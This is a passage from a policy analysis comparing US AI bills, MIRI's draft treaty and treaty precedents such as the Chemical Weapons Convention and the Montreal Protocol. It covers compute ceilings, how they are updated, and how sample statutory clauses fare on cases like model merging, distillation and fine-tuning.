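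This leaves room to bargain, but the diplomats' aim is narrower than the bill's own ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill, which defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors say today's models can automate research. If diplomats won a worldwide ban on superintelligence alone, American companies would still be under a much stricter law than their Chinese competitors. The bill should either add the precursors to the diplomats' aims or specify what happens to the precursor ban once a treaty exists.

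Liccardo and Kiley's bill is more detailed about the talks. According to the news agency IANS, it would direct the State Department and other parts of the administration to negotiate safeguards covering model tests, independent audits, transparency, incident reports and ways to verify compliance. The talks would focus on loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and major cyber threats. The bill would also set up a crisis hotline between the two governments, remove legal barriers to narrowly defined discussions between safety experts, and authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

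Liccardo argues that specialists need to develop shared measurements and tests before political leaders can usefully meet. This avoids setting a numerical limit before anyone knows how to check it. But a mandate to discuss "safeguards" could produce years of meetings and no limit. The bill relies on monthly updates to Congress to keep the talks moving. It should allow officials to give some of these updates in secret, because neither government will make a tentative offer if it expects the offer to become public soon afterward.

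The bill would forbid participants from sharing proprietary information, material that could help someone distil a model, or sensitive security information. That is sensible for early discussions between experts, but an inspector checking a training run may need to see proprietary details such as the model's design. A later agreement would need its own rule on what inspectors may see, and Congress should make clear that the ban on sharing does not settle that question.

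### What Congress can require of a president

Neither bill can make an unwilling president negotiate well. Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators have urged Trump to seek a formal agreement with Xi Jinping, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. But Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he describes AI development as a race the United States must win.

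Presidents claim sole power over international negotiations, including whether to start them and what to offer. The Supreme Court supported that claim in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), though in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) it warned that foreign affairs do not free a president from ordinary checks by Congress. In 1989, Congress ordered the secretary of state to begin talks on protecting sea turtles from shrimp nets. An environmental group sued to enforce the order, and a federal appeals court refused in 1993 because the Constitution leaves negotiation to the president. The same law banned shrimp imports from countries without comparable protection for turtles, and another court later made the government apply that ban worldwide. Congress could therefore use trade rules to give other countries a reason to negotiate, even though it could not compel the talks.

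A safer method is for Congress to offer the president a quick vote on an agreement in return for following its objectives. A 2015 trade law, now expired, listed those objectives and required the president to give 90 days' notice before starting talks and another 90 before signing an agreement. The text also had to be public for 60 days before signing. If the president complied, Congress would vote quickly and without amendments. A president who ignored the objectives could still negotiate, but risked losing the quick vote.

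The Atomic Energy Act sets nine conditions for agreements on civil nuclear cooperation, such as international inspections and an American right to demand the return of material after a nuclear test. An agreement that meets all nine can take effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. An agreement that departs from any of them needs a joint resolution of approval. An AI statute could use the same structure, letting an agreement take effect unless Congress objects if it sets a ceiling at or below the American one and admits inspectors, and requiring congressional approval for anything weaker.

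Congress's position is strongest at the final stage, when an agreement must be enforced domestically. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a president acting alone cannot make a treaty enforceable as domestic law if the treaty does not already have that effect. A president could promise Xi Jinping a limit on training, but would need a statute to imprison an American developer for exceeding it.

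### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft has the most complete set of numbers. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which includes any further training of a model built before the agreement took effect. Without this limit, a developer could take a much larger existing model, such as Grok 4, and improve it with another 10^24 FLOP. The hospital's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B is far below the monitored level, so the draft would allow it, whereas the Sanders and Casar pause would forbid it.

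To make the numbers enforceable, the draft would require monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At the working speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but five years to reach 10^24.

Runs above the monitored level could use only methods on an approved list, such as particular model designs, training algorithms and ways of generating data, to stop better methods from making a permitted run more dangerous. MIRI assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which would let a run of 10^24 FLOP match a present-day run of 10^25 FLOP in just over two years. Use of an unlisted method would also be evidence of forbidden research. A list of permitted methods works better than a list of banned ones when someone invents a method nobody foresaw, because the new method is forbidden until it is approved. The drawback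 is that every harmless improvement also has to wait for official approval. The draft's definition of a training run is also broad enough to cover models unrelated to language, though MIRI wants exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would control changes. Both members would have to agree to any new measure the Council itself adopted. They could delegate specific decisions to a technical body, which would also maintain the approved list, and either could veto that body's decisions. If they delegated the power to change the thresholds, a lower ceiling could take effect as long as neither objected; otherwise, both would have to vote for it. MIRI wants few countries involved in revisions to keep them quick, but every other country in the agreement would have to accept thresholds chosen by two rivals.

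MIRI intends the restrictions to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. One possible condition for lifting them is several years of success in solving problems with making AI follow human intentions. The Sanders and Casar ban includes no condition for lifting it. As Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reversing it would require Congress to act again, so the treaty's members could lift their limits while the American ban remained.

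### Why the proposed ceilings differ a thousandfold

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. Those four are MIRI's draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The last column of the table below uses the H100 working speed given earlier.

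| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Other numerical limits | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Post-training ban above 10^23 FLOP; monitoring above 16 H100s | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | 1 month |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s; licence above 10^17 FLOP/s | 8 years |
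| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s; licence above 10^18 FLOP/s | 8 years |

The proposed ceilings differ largely because they serve different purposes. Miotti and Aguirre would require licences from 10^25 FLOP, so officials could refuse a dangerous run well before it reached the ban. MIRI doubts that regulators know how to judge such a run, so its ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of that licensing threshold. It chose a low number because, as it acknowledges, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded MIRI's limit.

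The speed limits also make the two highest ceilings stricter than they look. A cluster running continuously at Miotti's maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one running at Aguirre's maximum would need about four months. The thousandfold gap between the proposals overstates their disagreement about the danger, because training efficiency changes quickly. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the gap represents three years of progress.

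A lower ceiling is safer if everyone obeys it, but harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, as long as nobody is hiding them. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container and could reach 10^24 FLOP in under ten months. The satellite finding comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, the finding explains why MIRI pairs its low ceiling with a search for existing chips and a very low limit on how many can go unmonitored. A country that adopted the 10^24 figure without those measures could not check whether other countries were complying.

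The American bill's threshold of 10^25 is ten times higher than MIRI's agreement would allow and a hundred times lower than a treaty limit of 10^27. A statute can set a number without constraining diplomats, but it has to specify what happens if a treaty sets a different one.

### How treaties change their technical terms

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a general ban with lists that its members can change. The ban covers any toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in a type and amount that suit that purpose. The three lists of chemicals determine what members must declare and what inspectors visit, but a chemical missing from them can still be an illegal weapon.

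In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent that was on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but the convention's general ban already covered it. In November 2019, members agreed to add Novichok agents to the strictest list, and the change took effect in June 2020. Such a technical change can pass without a vote if the convention's executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If any member objects, all the members decide.

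MIRI's draft works in a similar way. It bans superintelligence in general terms and treats any unauthorised development above its numerical limits as an attempt to build it. An AI agreement could therefore still work with a badly chosen threshold, provided the general ban also applied below it.

A treaty's general ban causes trouble when a legislature copies it into criminal law. Congress did this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and prosecutors later charged a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on her rival's car door and mailbox. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bond v. United States* (2014) that the law did not cover such an ordinary local crime. A national AI law should base its criminal offences on the treaty's numerical limits and enforce the general ban through orders against particular systems.

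The Montreal Protocol has a faster way to tighten its limits. Members can adjust the schedule for a chemical already under control by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment binds all members, including those that voted against it, normally after six months. In 1987, developed countries promised to halve their use of certain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. Members changed this in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 moved the deadline to the start of 1996.

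Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can vote to adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the result binds all of them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members of an AI treaty could likewise adjust the compute ceiling by a vote but require ratification for a limit on something new, such as inference compute. Governments are more likely to accept binding votes if they know what the votes can change.

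### Using an annex without giving up control

American law already refers to the Montreal Protocol's changing schedule. The Clean Air Act set its own dates for ending CFC production, required the Environmental Protection Agency to move them earlier if the protocol did, and made the stricter rule apply if the two conflicted. The agency used this power in 1993 to move the deadline for CFCs from 2000 to 1996. Companies had to obey an American regulation, which they could challenge in an American court.

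A federal appeals court explained the limits of tying American law to an international agreement in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The members of the Montreal Protocol had decided how much of the pesticide methyl bromide American farmers could use under an exemption from the protocol's ban. An environmental group argued that the EPA had to follow the details of that decision. The court held that the decision was a political commitment rather than American law, and warned that treating it as law would raise serious doubts about handing legislative power to an international body.

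A training statute that simply adopted a treaty's ceiling "as amended from time to time" would invite the same objection. This version keeps the final step in American hands:

> (a) If an agreement that Congress has approved sets a lower ceiling than this Act, the Secretary shall adopt the lower ceiling by rule within 180 days, but may not go below 10^24 operations. (b) Paragraph (a) also applies when the parties later lower the agreement's ceiling. No person's duties under this Act change until the Secretary's rule takes effect. (c) If the agreement allows a higher ceiling, the ceiling in this Act stays the same unless Congress raises it by joint resolution. (d) This Act remains in force if the agreement ends or the United States withdraws.

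Paragraph (a) lets diplomats agree to any limit from the current American ceiling down to 10^24 without amending the statute again. Paragraph (b) gives developers notice, so they don't have to keep track of a foreign committee's decisions. Paragraph (c) is the strictest, and diplomats may dislike it because an American promise to let companies train up to the treaty's ceiling would need another vote in Congress.

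If the treaty's members lowered the ceiling to 3 × 10^23, the Secretary could not lower the national limit to match, and the United States would be violating the treaty until Congress acted. American negotiators should therefore insist on a right to object to changes, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, or a veto like the one in MIRI's draft. Congress could then require the president to notify it 30 days before allowing the ceiling to fall below 10^24.

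The Secretary's rule should adopt the treaty's counting method as well as its compute limit. MIRI's draft treaty converts operations into their 16-bit equivalent if that gives a higher total, so a 32-bit operation would presumably count as two. A training run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations would then exceed a treaty ceiling of 10^24 but be legal under an American law with the same ceiling that counted every operation equally.

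## Testing a draft clause on hard cases

A drafter can find many of a clause's faults before a court does by testing the clause on awkward but likely cases. The clause below is an illustration, not a recommendation. It has a compute limit, a rule for adding up compute, a capability test, an updating power with a default, and a research exemption.

> (1) No person may train or modify an AI model if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.
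>
> (2) Training compute means every operation used to train the model or any earlier model whose weights it incorporates, whoever performed the operation. Each operation counts once.
>
> (3) No person may train or operate an AI model that completes at least half of the tasks in the Schedule.
>
> (4) The Secretary may by rule change the number in paragraph (1) to keep lawful models from becoming more capable than they could be at enactment. In any year without such a rule, the number falls by half. It may never fall below 10^24.
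>
> (5) Paragraph (1) does not apply to research whose main purpose is to make AI safer.

The Schedule would be a list of tests attached to the act, covering weapons design, hacking and automated AI research.

Three other texts can be tested on the same cases. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the section-by-section summary of H.R. 10538, Sanders and Casar's bill, defines advanced AI as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. The FRONTIER Act uses its 10^26 threshold as a trigger, so "covered" means only that duties may begin. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 and post-training above 10^23, and requires approval for any run above 10^22.

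If the table used the same compute figures throughout, the results would mostly reflect how high each threshold is. No model built or changed in these cases would reach 10^26, while MIRI's ceiling would forbid most of them. To compare the wording, the table multiplies the compute figures by ten for the FRONTIER Act and divides them by ten for MIRI's draft.

| Case | Should a ceiling cover it? | Sample clause | H.R. 10538 | FRONTIER Act | MIRI's draft |
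|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Two models of 6 × 10^24 merged | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |
| Hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model trained above the line | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but without the main duties | No |
| Small model distilled from a very large one | Yes, if it inherits a dangerous ability | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No ban, but needs approval |
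| Model below the line that gains its ability from heavy inference compute | Only through a capability test | Unclear | Not by the pause; perhaps by the permanent ban | No | Only if it amounts to superintelligence |
| New run of 2 × 10^25 for a safety experiment | Yes, with a way to get permission | No | Yes | Yes, but it may go ahead | Yes, unless officials exempt it |
| Three years later: what a run at the line can achieve, compared with enactment, if efficiency triples yearly | No more than at enactment | 3.4 times as much compute | 27 times, unless officials adjust the line | 27 times, or more if officials raise the line | 27 times, unless officials lower the line |

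### Reinforcement learning, merging and distillation

In the first case, the sample clause counts "every operation", so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer would have to stop two-thirds of the way through the reinforcement learning, which is the right result for a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act gives the same result because it names reinforcement learning. The definition in H.R. 10538's summary does not mention stages of training. A court would probably count reinforcement learning, since engineers and ordinary speakers both call it training, but a developer could argue that only the first run counts.

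MIRI's draft covers the case through its separate limit on post-training. After scaling, the base run of 8 × 10^23 is below the main ceiling, but the reinforcement learning of 3 × 10^23 is three times the post-training limit. The draft has no express rule for adding the stages together. A base run of 9.5 × 10^23 followed by post-training of 9 × 10^22 comes to 1.04 × 10^24, which is above the main ceiling, although neither stage exceeds its own limit. A regulator could treat the two as one run, since the draft's definition covers "any computational process" that optimises a model. In practice the gap is small, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each stage in writing.

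Merging two models is a harder case, but the sample clause covers it because "modify" includes combining their weights, and counting "any earlier model whose weights it incorporates" gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25.

H.R. 10538's summary does not address merging. The pause covers the merged model if "trained on" includes all the training behind its weights, but not if it means a single run, because neither run was large enough. The FRONTIER Act refers to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular. A developer could argue that each run should be counted separately, but under a general rule for reading federal statutes, the singular includes the plural unless the context shows otherwise, so a court could add the compute from both runs. MIRI's draft defines training as optimising a model by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Averaging two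 sets of weights does not meet that definition. Searching for the best proportions for mixing the models would, but it would use very little compute.

In the earlier distillation example, a 30-billion-parameter student learned from 10 trillion tokens written by a much larger teacher. Training the student took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the text took another 10^25. Whether the student is legal under the sample clause depends on whether the operations that generated the text were "used to train the model". If they were, the total is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the student is illegal; otherwise, it is well below the ceiling. The phrase "trained on" in H.R. 10538's summary is ambiguous in the same way.

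The FRONTIER Act is a little more open to the broad reading, because its count "includes" the original run and later changes, and "includes" usually introduces examples rather than a complete list. MIRI's draft counts only the student's training, which after scaling is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, below the ceiling but high enough to need approval. The developer could also use only approved methods of generating data. A much smaller student would avoid these requirements. Training a three-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the approval threshold.

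### The hospital and the safety experiment

The sample clause would stop the hospital in the earlier example from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B because of the words "modify" and "whoever performed the operation". The second phrase closes the loophole that arises when companies pass a model from one to the next, so a drafter cannot just delete it.

H.R. 10538 produces the same bad result during its pause. Its effect on the hospital after the pause is less clear. According to Stan, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a federal charter. A hospital that adapts a model for its own wards may not be "building" one, but if it charged another hospital for the adapted model, it would probably be selling one.

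The FRONTIER Act would treat the hospital better, even if the original model were above 10^26. Once fine-tuned on medical notes, the model might no longer be "designed for generality of output", as the Act's definition requires. Even if it were, the duties to publish a safety plan and pay for yearly audits apply only to a developer that, with its affiliates, had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. A large hospital group would be exempt because it easily meets the revenue test but not the spending test, and the Act requires both. MIRI's draft protects the hospital through a compute threshold instead, since it requires approval only from 10^22 upward.

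In the safety experiment, a laboratory trains a new model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP to test whether a method of detecting deception still works at that size. The run would cost about $28 million at the earlier price. Paragraph (5) of the sample clause exempts the run because of the words "main purpose", but the same words would also exempt a company that trained its next product and published a safety paper about it. The exemption has no upper limit, so a run a hundred times larger would be exempt on the same grounds.

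Another problem is that the exemption applies only to paragraph (1). Testers need it more for paragraph (3), which forbids anyone to "operate" a model that completes half the tasks. An independent tester would therefore break the law by running the Schedule's tasks on a model that turned out to be dangerous enough to complete half of them.

H.R. 10538's pause would stop the experiment, and Sanders and Casar's short summary mentions no exemption for research. Under the FRONTIER Act the laboratory could go ahead. Its run would cost about $280 million after scaling, so if the laboratory did little else, it would also stay below the $1 billion spending test and avoid the main duties. MIRI's draft would ban the run unless the treaty's technical body authorised it. That body could make exceptions, even for runs above the ceiling, for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities its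 director considered safe, but the United States or China could veto them. MIRI's draft is closest to what a ceiling needs, because officials see the plan before the run and the default is refusal.

### Ability that comes from inference

Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP has a two per cent chance of completing each task in the Schedule on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent and software can recognise a correct answer, the model will complete just under half the tasks with 34 attempts at each and just over half with 35. Paragraph (3) of the sample clause does not specify the number of attempts. A developer would say that "completes" means on the first try, which makes the model lawful, while a regulator would say that anyone willing to pay for 35 attempts has a model that can do the work.

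The pause in H.R. 10538 would not apply, because the model's training total is too low, but the permanent ban might, depending on its wording, which accounts describe differently. The sponsors' announcement, in the Orlando Advocate, mentions only "domains", while Stan describes the bill text as covering a system that beats humans in most domains or tasks. Heavy inference helps most where answers are easy to check, so it could take a model past humans on a long list of tasks without making it better than them at whole fields of work. The ban would then apply only if it covered tasks as well as domains.

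The FRONTIER Act does not cover the model, because it counts the compute with which a model "was trained". MIRI's draft deliberately leaves inference out of its compute limits. MIRI argues that governments should stop training before a dangerous model exists, because controlling how people run one would require much more invasive measures. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes techniques such as prompting, which leave the weights unchanged. The treaty's general ban would still apply to a system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, however it acquired that ability, but that threshold is far higher than those in the sample clause's tests.

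### The same words three years later

If the Secretary never acts, the ceiling in the sample clause falls to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as MIRI assumes, a run at that ceiling will be equivalent to a run of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP at enactment. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it will be equivalent to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. In both cases, the clause allows models more capable than those it was written to stop.

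The outcome depends on the phrases "falls by half" and "never fall below 10^24". Holding ability steady at the threefold rate would require a ceiling of about 3.7 × 10^23, which the clause forbids. After about two years, the aim conflicts with the lower bound in paragraph (4), and a court could not enforce the aim. The phrase "in any year without such a rule" is another weakness, because a Secretary could avoid the halving by issuing a rule that lowered the number by one per cent. Someone would then have to challenge the rule in court.

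The clause also becomes stricter for people its drafters never meant to cover. On the first anniversary, the ceiling falls to 5 × 10^24 operations, below the 6.3 × 10^24 used to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A hospital that had switched to that model to comply with the law would then have to stop modifying it too.

Nobody could replace tests in the Schedule that had gone stale by then, because paragraph (4) lets the Secretary change only the compute number.

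H.R. 10538 would reportedly let officials adjust its threshold every year, so its result depends on whether they adjust it and which purpose they choose. The FRONTIER Act lets officials make only changes that cover fewer models. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, so if those restrictions work, efficiency should improve more slowly than the table assumes.

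### One revision and what it breaks

A second version of the clause tries to deal with these failures:

> (1) No person may train or modify an AI model if its training compute exceeds the ceiling. The ceiling is 10^25 operations. It falls by half on each anniversary of enactment, but never below 10^24.
>
> (2) Training compute means every operation used to train the model, to generate training data for it, or to train any earlier model whose weights it incorporates, whoever performed the operation. Each operation counts once.
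>
> (3) No person may train an AI system, or offer one to others, if it completes at least half of the tasks in the Schedule when allowed 1,000 attempts at each.
>
> (4) The Secretary may by rule lower the ceiling faster, but not below 10^24, and may replace tests in the Schedule with tests of the same abilities.
>
> (5) Paragraph (1) does not apply to changes to a finished model that together use less than 10^22 operations, whoever makes them.
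>
> (6) The Secretary may license a training run above the ceiling for safety research if the model stays in an inspected facility and nobody uses it for any other purpose.

The hospital can now fine-tune its model, the laboratory can apply for a licence, and testers can run a dangerous model without breaking the law. A Secretary can no longer block a reduction in the ceiling by issuing a trivial rule.

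But the exemption that helps the hospital also covers merging models. Averaging two models of 100 billion weights each takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, far below the 10^22 allowance, so a developer could merge ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and treat the merger as a small change. The first draft would have counted 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the merged model. Excluding mergers from the exemption would close this gap, but it would also stop two hospitals from combining their fine-tuned versions of the same open-weight model, even though the shared base counts only once.

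The allowance has other drawbacks. Someone could use all of it, for about $14,000, to strip a model's safeguards. The word "together" prevents a chain of small changes from adding up to a large one, but it means the hospital has to find out what changes previous owners made. The allowance may also become too generous over time. If fine-tuning became ten times as efficient each year, in three years 10^22 operations would achieve what takes 10^25 now. According to MIRI's draft, an invention that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference could threaten the draft's own limits with little warning.

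Counting generated data puts the distilled student above the ceiling, but it does so based on how much text the teacher generated, when the concern is what the teacher can do. If the developer used eight trillion tokens instead of ten, the total would be about 9.4 × 10^24 and the student would be legal, while a harmless translation model trained on ten trillion generated tokens would still be illegal. Small companies that buy training data would also need the seller to tell them how much compute went into it.

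Fixing the number of attempts makes the capability test predictable but also much stricter. A model with a one in a thousand chance of completing each task on a single attempt would complete about 63 per cent of the tasks if given 1,000 attempts at each. Many such models would be too unreliable and expensive to help an attacker. Testing would also be expensive, since a Schedule with 100 tasks could require 100,000 attempts per model. Even then, a state that could afford 10,000 attempts at each task might get a dangerous ability from a model that passed the test.

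Removing "operate" from paragraph (3) protects testers, but it also lets a company keep using a dangerous model internally if training finished before the law took effect. The Secretary can now only lower the ceiling, so Congress would have to raise it if efficiency improved more slowly than expected. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, the largest lawful run after three years would have only about 42 per cent of the effective compute of one at enactment.

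The drafter could easily fix three of these problems by excluding mergers of models with no shared base, forbidding the removal of safeguards, and restoring "operate" with an exception for testers. Each fix would need its own definition, and the drafter would have to test the revised clause on all seven cases again. The distillation problem is harder to fix because counting operations doesn't measure what a student model has learned.

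### A checklist for reading a bill

Answering these questions requires the bill's text, since even careful press reports can mislead. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that the FRONTIER Act would set obligations according to what a system can do, but in the bill's text, thresholds for compute, revenue and spending determine who has those obligations. Obernolte said in September that the parts of his AI package could be combined into one bill, which could break definitions and cross-references that worked separately.

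- Does each number forbid something or only start a duty? If it does both, can officials change the two separately?
- Would two engineers with the same logs get the same compute total after reinforcement learning, a merger and distillation?
- Can someone who downloads a model find out whether the law covers it before changing it?
- If one company trains a model and another modifies it, which of them is responsible?
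- Does the capability test fix the comparison group, the number of attempts and the tools, and can someone replace it when it goes stale?
- What will the limit allow in three years if nobody acts and training becomes three or ten times as efficient each year?
- Can officials move the limit in the direction that the danger would require, and what stops them from moving it the other way?
- Can a safety tester lawfully run a model that turns out to be forbidden?
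- Does any exemption, read literally, cancel another part of the law?
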